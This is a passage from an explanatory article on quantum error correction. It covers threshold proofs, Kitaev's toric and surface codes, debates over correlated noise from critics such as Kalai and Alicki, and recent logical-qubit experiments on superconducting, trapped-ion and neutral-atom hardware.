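The full analysis came in 1997, when Knill, Laflamme and Zurek, in *Resilient Quantum Computation*, worked out a threshold for the seven-qubit code. Their rough version is easy to follow. A controlled-NOT gate between two logical qubits involves 14 physical qubits. About 86 operations act on each of them before the computer can remove an error, so there are

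14 × 86 = 1,204

places for a fault. That makes about 725,000 pairs, and the threshold is one divided by that number, or a little over 10⁻⁶.

Their careful count gave similar results. For the Clifford gates, they found at most 337,195 dangerous pairs if idle qubits make no errors and 743,215 if they do. The corresponding thresholds are 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. To go beyond the Clifford gates, the group added an ancilla prepared in the state

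cos(π/8)|0⟩ + sin(π/8)|1⟩

from which a computer can build Shor's Toffoli gate. Preparing this state reliably takes a longer circuit, which lowers the thresholds to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.9 × 10⁻⁶.

These values are proved, and they hold for more than independent random faults. They apply whenever the probability of faults at any k chosen places is at most pᵏ. The proof also covers some errors that add up in a consistent direction, such as gates that always rotate too far. For those errors, the same values limit the size of the change in the state instead of its probability. Probability is the square of such a change, so a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the change corresponds to an error probability of only 10⁻¹². But Knill and colleagues assumed that the ordinary computer processing the syndromes makes no mistakes.

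They also give a short account of Kitaev's proof, which covered independent random errors and used Shor's Toffoli gate. Kitaev read the syndrome in a different way, using codes in which each check involves a limited number of qubits. This was less efficient than Shor's method and gave a much lower threshold. But Kitaev's interest in small checks led him to another kind of code, and many experimenters now use codes descended from it.

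### Kitaev's toric code

Kitaev's 1997 paper *Fault-tolerant quantum computation by anyons* described a code that becomes stronger as it grows, without being built in levels. The code uses a square grid with k squares along each side. The grid's left edge is joined to its right edge and its top to its bottom, which forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Each line between two neighbouring corners holds one qubit, so the code uses 2k² qubits in all.

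The code has two kinds of check, and each involves four qubits:

- For every square, the check ZZZZ on the four qubits around it, which tests whether they contain an even number of 1s.
- For every corner, the check XXXX on the four qubits that meet there.

A square and a corner share either no qubits or two, so measuring one check never disturbs the result of another. With these checks, the code stores two logical qubits.

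A phase flip on one qubit changes the results of the corner checks at the qubit's two ends. If the next qubit also has a phase flip, the check at their shared corner changes twice and looks normal again. A chain of phase flips is therefore visible only at its ends. Bit flips behave the same way, except that they change the checks on squares, so their chains run from square to square.

To correct the errors, we pair up the checks that have changed and flip the qubits along a short path between each pair. This path can differ from the one the errors took. If the two paths together enclose a patch of the grid, the flips around that patch don't affect the encoded state. The correction fails only when the errors and the repair together form a loop that goes all the way around the torus, because such a loop changes the stored data without changing any check. The shortest such loop contains k qubits,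 so k is the code distance. A grid with k = 10 has 200 qubits and can correct any four errors.

The code is guaranteed to correct any pattern of up to four errors in 200 qubits. It also corrects most patterns with many more errors, because they consist of short, scattered chains. Kitaev pointed out that the code corrects almost any pattern affecting a fixed fraction of the qubits, if that fraction is small enough.

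A rough count shows why there is a threshold. Assume that the checks are perfect and that the operator always chooses the shortest repair. For a loop of length L to form, at least half its qubits must have had real errors, since otherwise a shorter repair was available. There are at most 2ᴸ ways to choose which qubits had errors, and each choice has a probability of at most p^(L/2). A path across the grid can continue in three directions at each corner, so there are about 3ᴸ possible loops from any starting point. Multiplying the three factors gives

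2ᴸ × 3ᴸ × p^(L/2) = (36p)^(L/2)

If p is below 1/36, or about 2.8 per cent, this shrinks as L grows. A dangerous loop is at least k long, so the failure probability falls exponentially as the grid gets larger. The count overestimates the failure probability, and the actual threshold under these conditions is about 11 per cent.

Real checks sometimes give false results. Dennis, Kitaev, Landahl and Preskill showed in *Topological Quantum Memory* (2002) how to handle this by repeating the checks and treating time as a third dimension of the grid. A false result appears in one round and disappears in the next, so it looks like a short chain running through time. The operator then pairs the ends of chains in three dimensions. If check results are wrong as often as qubits are, the threshold is about 3 per cent.

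Each check involves at most four neighbouring qubits, however large the grid, which is a great practical advantage over Shor's larger codes. A concatenated code needs gates between blocks that may be far apart, and moving qubits together takes extra operations.

Kitaev also hoped that the hardware could correct itself. He compared this to a magnetic disk, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way and pull a stray one back into line. In his proposed material, every violated check would raise the energy, so errors would tend to disappear if the material was kept cold. The ends of error chains behave like particles, called anyons, and moving one kind around the other reverses the sign of the quantum state. A computer could use such movements as gates, but in the toric code they produce only simple flips of the stored qubits, so Kitaev proposed more complicated materials for full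 computation. Most experimenters have instead used the code by measuring the checks repeatedly.

### The surface code

A chip is flat, so joining its opposite edges is awkward. Sergey Bravyi and Kitaev showed in *Quantum codes on a lattice with boundary* (1998) that a flat patch also works if it has two kinds of edge. This design is called the surface code. A chain of phase flips can end undetected on one pair of opposite edges, and a chain of bit flips on the other pair. The patch holds one logical qubit, whose data are lost if a chain crosses from one edge to the opposite one.

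In the most compact version, a patch with code distance d has d² data qubits and d² − 1 ancillas, one for each check. The smallest patch that can correct an error has d = 3 and uses 17 qubits. Below the threshold, a common approximation for the probability of a logical error in each round of checks is

0.1 × (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

With p = 0.001 and a threshold of 0.01, each increase of two in the distance makes logical errors ten times rarer. A distance of 21 gives a logical error rate of about 10⁻¹² and takes 881 physical qubits. A physical error rate of 0.001 is far too high for the concatenated code in the earlier example, which had a threshold of 10⁻⁴.

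### How high the threshold is

When Kitaev wrote his paper in 1997, estimates of the threshold ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 300, and he remarked that the true value was unknown. The threshold depends on the code, the circuits and the noise, so designers can raise it by finding better codes and circuits.

Published thresholds also differ in whether they come from proofs or simulations. A proof gives a lower bound on the threshold, while a simulation estimates its actual value, usually for simple random noise. Proofs give much lower figures because they allow for the worst possible errors and count many harmless combinations of faults as failures. Knill and colleagues called their own values "overly pessimistic" for these reasons and mentioned simulations that already suggested much higher ones.

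In 2005, Aliferis and colleagues proved a bound about 30 times higher than the Los Alamos bound for computation with noisy idle qubits. At the time, no one had proved a higher bound. They used a computer to sort the combinations of faults in their circuits into harmful and harmless ones.

Knill had meanwhile found a way to tolerate much more noise. His method puts most of the work into preparing ancilla states, checks them with codes that detect errors without correcting them, and discards every state that fails. *Accuracy threshold for postselected quantum computation*, published by Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill in 2007, reports that simulations put the method's threshold above 1 per cent, and proves a lower bound of about 0.1 per cent. The disadvantage is that the method discards many states when the error rate is high.

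Surface-code thresholds rose over the same period. Robert Raussendorf and Jim Harrington simulated a complete scheme for computing on a flat grid in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with high threshold in two dimensions* (2007). Wang, Fowler and Hollenberg then improved how a computer pairs up the ends of error chains in *Surface code quantum computing with error rates over 1%* (2011). Austin Fowler proved that a threshold exists with realistic gates in *Proof of finite surface code threshold for matching* (2012).

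| Work | Code or method | Proved lower bound | Estimate or simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aharonov and Ben-Or, 1996 | CSS and related codes | above zero | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Knill and colleagues, 1997 | Seven-qubit code, concatenated | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ | – |
| Aliferis and colleagues, 2005 | One-error code, concatenated | 2.73 × 10⁻⁵ | – |
| *Accuracy threshold for postselected quantum computation*, 2007 | Knill's method with discarded states | 1.04 × 10⁻³ | above 10⁻² |
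| Raussendorf and Harrington, 2007 | Surface code | – | 7.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Wang and colleagues, 2011 | Surface code | – | 1.1 to 1.4 × 10⁻² |
| Fowler, 2012 | Surface code | 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ | – |

The threshold usually quoted for the surface code is still about 1 per cent when every gate, measurement and idle step can fail. It is lower than the 3 per cent given above because measuring one check takes several gates, each of which can introduce an error. The 1 per cent figure comes from simulations, and the proved bound is less than a tenth of that. An engineer whose hardware has an error rate between the two is relying on simulations for evidence that error correction will work.

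### What the protection costs

Below the threshold, the overhead of error correction is guaranteed to grow only slowly with the length of the computation, but it can still be enormous. For the circuits in *Resilient Quantum Computation*, each level of concatenation multiplies the resources for a gate by up to about 1,000, so four levels could take as many as a trillion physical operations for each logical gate. Knill and colleagues admitted that this "can be quite daunting in practice", but expected better codes to reduce the overhead.

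Better codes and algorithms have since greatly reduced the resources needed. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a surface-code computer with 20 million physical qubits would take eight hours to factor a 2,048-bit number, a size widely used in encryption. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) reduced the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. Both estimates assume an error rate of 0.1 per cent per gate.

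Daniel Gottesman proved in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with constant overhead* (2013) that the number of physical qubits per logical qubit need not grow with the length of the computation, using codes that store many logical qubits in one block and whose checks each involve only a few qubits. Bravyi and colleagues found practical examples in *High-threshold and low-overhead fault-tolerant quantum memory* (2024). One stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical qubits, including ancillas, while the surface code would need nearly 3,000 for the same protection. Its simulated threshold is about 0.7 per cent, close to that of the surface code. The drawbacks are that each qubit must connect to six others, some far away on the chip, and that computing with the stored qubits is harder than storing them.

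## What the theorem assumes about noise

The threshold theorem makes five assumptions about the hardware:

- The error rate of each operation is below the threshold.
- Errors in different places are independent, or close to it.
- The computer can operate on many qubits at once.
- It can bring in fresh ancillas throughout the computation.
- The error rate per operation does not rise as the computer gets bigger.

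Someone can accept the proof and still doubt that a real machine could meet all five conditions. Most criticism since 1996 has taken this form.

### When a condition fails

If errors are frequent enough, no code or circuit design can help. Gil Kalai (2009), in *Quantum Computers*, reviews several proofs of this for depolarizing noise, which replaces a qubit with a completely random one. Aharonov and Ben-Or showed that if each qubit depolarizes with a probability of 97 per cent at every step, an ordinary computer can simulate the quantum computer. Kempe, Regev and colleagues later showed that fault tolerance already fails at 35.7 per cent when gates act on one or two qubits. Simulations of Knill's method put its threshold as high as 3 per cent, so the best possible threshold probably lies between 3 and 35.7 per cent.

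*Resilient Quantum Computation* showed that the theorem does not require errors to be completely independent. But a single event can still destroy the data if it damages more qubits than the code can correct. If such an event occurs once in a billion rounds and damages large blocks as severely as small ones, the data will last about a billion rounds, however large the code is.

A quantum computer that performs only one gate at a time cannot keep up with the decay of its idle qubits. Suppose it has 10,000 qubits, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of an error per step. By the time it has acted on every qubit once, a given qubit has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of having had no error. Aharonov and Ben-Or proved that an ordinary computer can simulate any noisy quantum computer that performs only one gate at a time.

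Longer computations need more qubits, so an error rate that rises with the size of the machine also limits how long a computation can run. For example, if the rate is 0.1 per cent with 1,000 qubits and grows in proportion to their number, it reaches the surface code's threshold of about 1 per cent at 10,000 qubits.

### Fresh ancillas and entropy

Fresh ancillas carry away the disorder, or entropy, that noise adds to the data. *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* (Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, 1996) analyzes a computer that must start with all its qubits and can never reset one.

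They defined the information in n qubits as

I = n − S

where S is the entropy in bits. If the state is completely known, I = n, and if it is completely random, I = 0. No gate can increase I. If noise replaces each qubit with a random one with probability p, each step multiplies I by at most 1 − p. After t steps, therefore,

I ≤ n(1 − p)ᵗ

With a million qubits and p = 0.01, less than one bit of information is left after about 1,375 steps. Doubling the number of qubits adds only 69 steps. To have one bit left after a million steps, the computer would need to start with about 10⁴³⁶⁵ qubits. So without fresh ancillas, the length of a useful computation grows only as the logarithm of the number of qubits.

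A computer could make its own fresh qubits from a large stock in the state |0⟩ by repeatedly taking majorities of three. This works if p is small, because |0⟩ is a known state, so the no-cloning theorem does not apply. But making one good qubit in t steps uses up 3ᵗ qubits of the original stock, or about 3.5 billion for t = 20.

Aharonov and colleagues proved that a similar limit applies to ordinary computers that use only reversible gates, which never discard information. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) extends the idea to grids of cells that all follow one reversible rule. Both kinds of computer, ordinary and quantum, regain their full power if they can set bits or qubits to 0 at any time.

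Ben-Or, Gottesman and Avinatan Hassidim later found that computers without fresh ancillas can run much longer under some kinds of noise. For instance, noise that makes qubits decay towards |0⟩ removes entropy by itself.

This result shows that the early pessimism was partly right. As Landauer had argued, a noisy computer has to send disorder into its surroundings. A quantum computer that cannot do so soon fails, whatever error-correcting code it uses. In quantum error correction, entropy leaves with the ancillas, so the codes obey the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of an isolated system never falls. In a debate published as *Dreams versus Reality* (2003), the physicist Daniel Lidar said that quantum codes astonished many people because they seemed to break this law.

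### Why the thermal time is not a limit

Fresh ancillas also explain why Unruh's thermal time, ħ/kT, does not limit a computer that corrects its errors. Unruh asked how long a whole memory could stay coherent on its own. With correction, the qubits only need to have few enough errors between rounds for the code to correct them.

Losses grow steadily after the thermal time, but they can grow slowly. If an ion kept its phase for one second, a gate lasting a tenth of a millisecond would have an error rate of about one in 10,000, even though the gate takes far longer than the thermal time. Lidar gave roughly this requirement, about 10,000 gates in the time a qubit takes to decohere.

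Steady losses are also easier to correct. In simple models, warm surroundings retain traces of a disturbance for roughly the thermal time. After that, new errors hardly depend on old ones, as the early threshold proofs assumed. Noise is harder to correct when new errors depend on much earlier ones.

### Noise with a memory

The main later critics base their cases on the threshold theorem's assumptions, not on a mistake in its proof. Robert Alicki, Mikhail Dyakonov and Kalai argue that nature does not satisfy those assumptions, while Julio Gea-Banacloche is concerned about the resources needed to satisfy them.

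In *Dynamical description of quantum computing* (2001), Alicki, Horodecki and colleagues questioned the assumption that noise acts on each qubit separately and doesn't depend on what the computer is doing. A code has to entangle many qubits to protect data, and the computer does this with gates that make the qubits interact. If the surroundings retain a trace of what happened to each qubit before and after these gates, the surroundings' later effect on the qubits depends on the whole sequence. Noise that began on single qubits can then act on several at once.

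Alicki and colleagues considered this unavoidable, because even the electromagnetic field of empty space has a memory. Its correlations fade as 1/t⁴, much more slowly than the exponential decay that Aharonov and Ben-Or had allowed. Alicki and colleagues still hoped that a modified theory of fault tolerance could deal with the joint errors, which have a special form, as if errors on single qubits had spread backwards in time.

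Three years later, Terhal and Burkard proved a threshold for noise with memory, or non-Markovian noise, in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation For Local Non-Markovian Noise*. In their basic model, each qubit has its own surroundings, whose memory can last for any length of time. The surroundings of two qubits can affect each other only while a gate acts on both qubits.

Their proof treats the computation as a sum over all possible patterns of faults. The contribution of a fault during one gate is at most

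λ₀t₀

where λ₀ is the maximum strength of the interaction between a qubit and its surroundings, and t₀ is the duration of the gate. This limit holds whatever state the surroundings are in, so it doesn't matter what they remember. If λ₀t₀ is small enough, all the patterns that would defeat the code add up to very little.

The disadvantage is that λ₀t₀ limits an amplitude rather than a probability, which is the square of an amplitude. *An introduction to reliable quantum computation* (2011) explains that without memory, different patterns of faults do not interfere, so their probabilities add up. With memory, the proof has to assume the worst case, in which their amplitudes add up. Suppose there are 100 harmful patterns, each with an amplitude of 0.001. If they do not interfere, the total probability is 0.0001. If their amplitudes add up, the total amplitude is 0.1 and the probability is 0.01,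 a hundred times higher.

In *Comments on Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation for Local Non-Markovian Noise*, Alicki (2004) replied that the proof's noise requirement was too strict. The proof needs λ₀t₀ to be below about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, which by his calculation means an error probability of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² per gate. This is a fair objection to treating the proved threshold as an engineering target, but it does not show that real computers need such accuracy, because the proof assumes a degree of interference that real noise is unlikely to have.

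Kalai writes that Alicki, Lidar and Paolo Zanardi raised another difficulty in 2006: fast gates, a constant supply of cold ancillas and surroundings without memory may be incompatible. If so, the problem affects only the proofs that assume surroundings without memory, and Terhal and Burkard's proof does not make that assumption.

### Noise over long distances

Terhal and Burkard still assumed that qubits affect each other only when the computer wants them to. In 2005, Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill, in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise*, allowed every pair of qubits to interact all the time, with surroundings that can have an unlimited memory. Their theorem requires the unwanted interactions on any one qubit to add up to less than a fixed amount:

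Σⱼ ‖Hᵢⱼ‖ t₀ < η₀

Here ‖Hᵢⱼ‖ is the strength of the unwanted interaction between qubits i and j, and the sum runs over all the other qubits.

Whether this sum stays below a fixed limit as the machine grows depends on how quickly the interaction weakens with distance. On a flat chip, the number of qubits at a distance of about r grows in proportion to r. If the interaction falls as 1/r, the qubits at each distance add the same total, so a chip ten times as wide, with 100 times as many qubits, has about ten times as much noise on each qubit. If the interaction falls as 1/r³, distant qubits add so little that the sum stays below a fixed limit. In D dimensions, the interaction must fall faster than 1/rᴰ. Interactions between magnetic dipoles fall as 1/r³, so the theorem covers them on a flat chip but not in a three-dimensional block.

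The proved threshold is extremely low. One unwanted interaction can damage two qubits at once, so in the worst case two faults together have strength η instead of η², and each counts as √η. A threshold of about 10⁻⁵ for single faults therefore becomes η₀ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰. Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill called this estimate discouraging but probably much too pessimistic, partly because it assumes that all harmful patterns reinforce one another.

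*Hamiltonian Formulation of Quantum Error Correction and Correlated Noise* (2007) uses a different method, modeling how errors spread through the surroundings over time. Its condition agrees with theirs in the case they studied, where distant qubits affect each other instantly. These results show that memory and long-range interactions do not rule out fault tolerance in principle if they are weak enough, but a large gap remains between what theorists have proved and what engineers can build.

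### Precision and energy

Dyakonov, a physicist at Montpellier, asked in 2006 whether fault-tolerant quantum computation was possible. He thought the mathematics was unrealistic because every proposed scheme contained some ideal element that no laboratory could supply. Terhal and Burkard, for example, assume that fresh ancillas are exactly in the state |0⟩ and that measurement records contain no errors. These assumptions simplify the proof, but fault tolerance doesn't require them. A badly prepared ancilla can count as another fault, and Aharonov and Ben-Or had already proved the theorem without reliable measurements.

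Dyakonov's best-known argument is that nobody could ever control the roughly 10³⁰⁰ continuous amplitudes that describe the state of 1,000 qubits. But an operator does not have to set them one by one. A thousand coins also have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, each with its own probability, yet someone can set all those probabilities by making each coin fair. In a quantum computer, the operator controls the gates, whose number grows with the length of the program, and the code needs only about one yes-or-no check per physical qubit. Dyakonov's objection would be much stronger if small gate errors accumulated, but syndrome measurements prevent that.

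Gea-Banacloche, of the University of Arkansas, studied the energy of the pulses that control the qubits. A laser pulse with an average of n photons varies randomly by about √n photons, so the gate it drives has an error probability of roughly 1/n. More accurate gates therefore need more energy. Without error correction, each gate in a billion-step computation would need about a billion photons, and a longer computation would need more per gate. With correction, the accuracy of each gate can stay the same however long the computation is. An error rate of 10⁻⁴ requires about 10,000 photons per gate. The total energy still grows with the number of gates, but it does not limit the length of a computation in principle.

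In the 2003 debate, Gea-Banacloche spoke against quantum computing but did not mention energy. He predicted that nobody would ever see a factoring machine with a million physical qubits, because it would take 20 or 30 years to build and people would have changed their encryption by then. He also said he was more optimistic than Carlton Caves, who spoke for the opposing side and had estimated 50 years for a general-purpose machine. According to the transcript, the speakers did not necessarily express their real views.

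### Kalai's conjecture

Kalai has been asking since 2005 what kind of noise would defeat error correction. His answer is noise that is correlated whenever qubits are entangled. He conjectures that for any two entangled physical qubits, noise has some probability t of completely randomising both together. He expects t to be about as large as the rate of such errors in an ordinary two-qubit gate, even if no gate has ever acted directly on that pair.

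Qubits 1 and 3 can become entangled through qubit 2 if a controlled-NOT gate acts on qubits 1 and 2, another acts on qubits 2 and 3, and the operator then measures qubit 2. If each gate independently randomises its two qubits with probability t, noise randomises qubits 1 and 3 together only if both gates fail, which happens with probability t². For t = 0.005, that is 0.000025. Kalai predicts a probability closer to 0.005, about 200 times higher.

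If he is right, larger codes will not help. Kalai (2026), in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, illustrates this with a model in which every pair of qubits has correlated errors of this kind. In each round, the probability that at least a third of the qubits fail together is at least about t/6, however many qubits there are. With t = 0.005, this happens on average at least once in about 1,200 rounds. Randomising a third of the qubits flips about a sixth of the total, which is more than the surface code can correct even with perfect checks.

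| Measurement | Standard noise models | Kalai's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Joint randomisation of two qubits entangled through a third | about t² | about t |
| Two given entangled qubits both fail in one round, if each fails with probability p | about p² for most pairs | at least a fixed fraction of p for many pairs |
| A large fraction of all qubits fail together | exponentially rarer as the machine grows | about as likely in a large machine as in a small one |

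The three-qubit experiment is possible on existing machines. Randomising one of two perfectly entangled qubits has the same effect as randomising both, so testing only that state can't distinguish the two kinds of noise. The experimenter therefore has to prepare qubits 1 and 3 in 16 combinations of known states, apply the same procedure to each, and work out from the results what the noise does. Errors in preparing and measuring the qubits make this harder.

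A clear result of about t² would refute the conjecture for that hardware. To support the conjecture, experiments on different kinds of hardware would have to show that the joint errors remain about as frequent as gate errors, even as engineers remove the known causes. Finding some correlated errors would not be enough, since every machine has those for ordinary reasons. Kalai says no single experiment could prove the conjecture, and he accepts a critic's remark that few experimenters are likely to think it worth testing.

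The main weakness of Kalai's conjecture is that it has no mechanism. One objection is that noise has no way of depending on whether qubits are entangled. Kalai replies that the physical processes that create entanglement also create correlated noise. That is reasonable for two qubits that have been through the same gate, but qubits 1 and 3 in the example never interact directly. He acknowledges that he arrived at the conjecture by looking for noise that would make fault tolerance fail, and says he never thought it alone should change anyone's mind about quantum computers.

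Most replies to Kalai have been stronger theorems. Preskill's *Sufficient condition on noise correlations for scalable quantum computing* (2012), which Kalai's work partly prompted, shows that fault tolerance survives correlated noise if interactions among qubits weaken fast enough as the number of qubits involved and the distance between them grow. Kalai doubts that they weaken this fast. In 2015 he and Greg Kuperberg proved that fault tolerance is possible even if errors spread from qubit to qubit. Kuperberg thought this answered Kalai's scepticism, but Kalai disagreed.

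Kalai restated his case against quantum computers in a book chapter in 2025. In September 2026 he still described his conjecture as open and called computationally superior quantum computers "inherently impossible". He now relies more on a separate argument, developed with Guy Kindler, which uses only standard noise. They argue that noise makes the output of a quantum computer without error correction easy for an ordinary computer to imitate. Kalai infers that such machines are unlikely to lead to good error correction either. He does not expect anyone to prove mathematically that quantum computers are impossible, or to derive this from an accepted law of physics.

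One of Kalai's examples is a surface code of distance 15, which takes 449 physical qubits. His conjecture may imply that such a code would have noise that is impossible under ordinary physics. He concludes that nobody can create the code with noise low and independent enough for fault tolerance. If experimenters created one, and its logical error rate kept falling as they increased the distance further, that would be strong evidence against him.

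## Whether real hardware is below the threshold

An experimenter can find out which side of the threshold a machine is on by running the same code at several distances. Let ε_d be the logical error rate per cycle at code distance d, where a cycle is one round of all the checks. Below the threshold, each increase of two in the distance should divide the logical error rate by the same factor:

Λ = ε_d/ε_(d+2) ≈ p_th/p

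If Λ is 2, the physical error rate is about half the threshold. If Λ is below 1, a larger code does worse than a smaller one.

A second test, called break-even, is whether the logical qubit lasts longer than the best physical qubit in the machine. A machine can pass either test and fail the other. Just below the threshold, a small code may still be worse than a bare qubit, because its checks add many errors and it can correct only a few. Reaching break-even with a code of one size is no evidence that a larger code would do better.

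### The record up to 2024

In 1998 David Cory and colleagues tested the three-qubit code against phase flips, using atomic nuclei in the molecules of a liquid as qubits. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) dates the first longer-lived logical qubit in a superconducting machine to 2016. That experiment stored the qubit in the many energy levels of an oscillator, so it did not test whether adding qubits helps.

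Earlier attempts at error correction typically made the error rate worse as they added qubits, according to the American Physical Society (2024). *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (Google Quantum AI, 2022) reported the first exception. The logical error rate fell from 3.028 per cent per cycle at distance 3 to 2.914 per cent at distance 5, so the reduction factor Λ was about 1.04. At that rate, even a very large code would bring little benefit. In March 2024 Preskill still described error correction as "not yet effective in current processors".

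### Google's surface code

Five months later, *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported a Λ of 2.14 ± 0.02. *Nature* later published the paper.

The main experiment used a chip with 105 superconducting qubits. A distance-7 surface code took up 101 of them: 49 data qubits, 48 ancillas for the checks and four for removing leakage. Leakage is an error in which a qubit enters an energy level that is neither 0 nor 1. The team prepared a known logical state, ran up to 250 cycles of 1.1 microseconds each, and then measured the data qubits. A program called a decoder used the syndromes to work out which errors had probably occurred and whether the stored value had flipped. For comparison, the team ran nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on parts of the same grid.

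The logical error rate was 0.143 per cent per cycle at distance 7. A Λ of 2.14 implies rates of about 0.31 per cent at distance 5 and 0.65 per cent at distance 3. After 250 cycles, the distance-3 code therefore gives the wrong value about 48 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing, and the distance-7 code about 26 per cent of the time.

The distance-7 qubit also passed the break-even test. It lasted 291 microseconds on average, compared with 85 for the median physical qubit on the chip and 119 for the best.

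The decoder in this experiment ran after the data had been collected. That is enough for a memory, but a computer sometimes needs the corrected result of one measurement before it can choose the next gate. If the decoder is slower than the checks, unprocessed syndromes pile up and the computation slows dramatically. On a second chip, with 72 qubits, the team decoded a distance-5 code during the run. The decoder returned its answer about 63 microseconds after the last cycle, and this delay did not grow even in runs of a million cycles. Λ was 2.0, compared with 2.18 when a slower, more accurate decoder processed the same data.

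All these error rates are still far too high for a long computation. The team estimated that a logical error rate of one in a million would require a distance-27 code with 1,457 physical qubits. By the same extrapolation, one in a trillion would require a distance of about 63 and nearly 8,000 qubits. Halving the physical error rate would make the distance-27 code about 16,000 times more reliable.

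### Bursts of correlated errors

The extrapolation assumes that, as the code grows, logical errors keep falling at the same rate. To look for an error rate at which this improvement stops, the Google team ran a repetition code, a longer version of the three-qubit code. It corrects only bit flips or only phase flips, so it reaches very low error rates with few qubits.

Their 2022 chip had an error floor of about one error per million cycles. High-energy events struck it every ten seconds or so and disturbed many qubits at once. The newer chip had redesigned junctions that resist such events. The team ran a distance-29 repetition code on it for 20 billion cycles. Up to about distance 11, logical errors fell by a factor of 8.4 each time the distance increased by two. Beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the error rate levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle.

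Six large bursts of errors caused the failures at the highest distances. They occurred about once an hour, or once every three billion cycles. Each affected a neighbourhood of roughly 30 qubits and faded over about 400 microseconds, or hundreds of cycles. In 2024 nobody knew what caused them.

A year later, Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, traced similar bursts to radiation. Radiation hitting the chip releases energy that breaks up pairs of electrons in the superconductor. The broken pairs lower the frequencies of nearby qubits by up to 3 megahertz for about a millisecond. A shift of 1 megahertz turns a qubit's phase through a full circle in a microsecond, about the length of one error-correction cycle.

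Kurilovich and colleagues ran a repetition code on one part of the chip and measured single qubits on the neighbouring part. Bursts of phase errors on the single qubits coincided with bursts in the code and lasted about as long. They call this a "plausible explanation" of the error floor. That caution is appropriate because they did not repeat the original 20-billion-cycle run.

They also found that extra pulses in each cycle reverse the phase drift, so that most of it cancels. With these pulses, bursts in the repetition code lasted about 10 microseconds instead of up to a millisecond. A second kind of error remains during those 10 microseconds, and the pulses may not work the same way for other codes.

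It is hard to say how much the bursts would harm a large surface code. A burst affecting thirty qubits would hit more than half of the 57 in the distance-29 repetition code, but only about 2% of a surface-code patch with 1,457. But some of the bursts that Kurilovich and colleagues recorded affected more than half of the 60 qubits they monitored. Bursts would also strike a million-qubit computer about four times a second if they were as frequent per qubit as on the 72-qubit chip.

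### Trapped ions

Logical errors have since fallen as code distance increased on other superconducting machines. Google has also improved its own chip, and Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives a more recent error rate for it of 0.0772 per cent per cycle. But the lowest published rate now comes from trapped ions.

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, used Helios, a machine built by the company Quantinuum with 98 barium ions as qubits. Colour codes are a relative of the surface code, and the smallest one is Steane's seven-qubit code. The researchers stored a logical qubit for 20 cycles at three distances:

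| Distance | Physical qubits, with ancillas | Runs | Failed runs | Logical error rate per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Λ was about 12, give or take two or three. The error rate at distance 7 is based on only three failures, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice the measured one. Even so, errors were clearly far rarer than on Google's 2024 chip. If Λ stayed at 12, a logical error rate of one in a trillion would take a distance of about 21 and some 660 physical qubits, compared with nearly 8,000 for Google's chip.

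Ions are accurate partly because the machine can move them and bring any two together, whereas a qubit on a chip interacts only with its neighbours. Leakage was a serious problem here too, because an ion has six energy levels outside the two that store the qubit, and one leaked ion can spread errors to many others. The researchers used laser pulses to return leaked ions to the qubit levels, which reduced the logical error rate at distance 5 by a factor of eight.

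The disadvantage of ions is speed. A cycle on Helios takes several milliseconds, thousands of times longer than on Google's chip.

### Neutral atoms

Machines that hold uncharged atoms in laser beams can also bring distant qubits together, so they can run Kitaev's toric code, which joins the opposite edges of a grid of qubits, without being built as a torus. Atom Computing and collaborators ran the code on ytterbium atoms (*Quantum error correction with the toric code*, 2026).

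The main difficulty was that atoms heat up and escape from their traps. In each cycle, the machine swapped the roles of data qubits and ancillas so that it could measure, cool and reset every atom after a few operations. It replaced lost atoms from a reserve and refilled the reserve during the run. Without the refills, errors rose sharply after about 15 cycles, but with them the code ran for up to 90 cycles at a steady error rate. The experiment directly tested the theorem's requirement for a continuous supply of fresh qubits.

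The evidence that larger codes help is weaker here. After four cycles, the 64-qubit code had fewer errors than the 32-qubit code, with Λ averaging 1.30. In the long runs, the rates for one type of logical error were 0.64 and 0.63 per cent per cycle, so the larger code had no measurable advantage. The team warned against extrapolating from the short runs and could not rule out that each operation becomes less accurate as the machine grows.

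In a separate test with a repetition code, the stored information lasted about 225 seconds, while individual atoms stayed in their traps for only 10 to 16 seconds. The machine kept replacing atoms, so none had to last the whole run. But the repetition code protected against only one kind of flip.

### From storage to computation

A computer has to apply gates to its logical qubits. Lavasani and colleagues tested such gates by running random sequences of up to 209 Clifford gates on a pair of logical qubits, using the transversal method. The error rate per gate was 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ for bare ions, 7 × 10⁻⁴ at distance 3 and 7 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 5, about a fourteenth of the bare-ion rate. Helios did not have enough ions to try distance 7.

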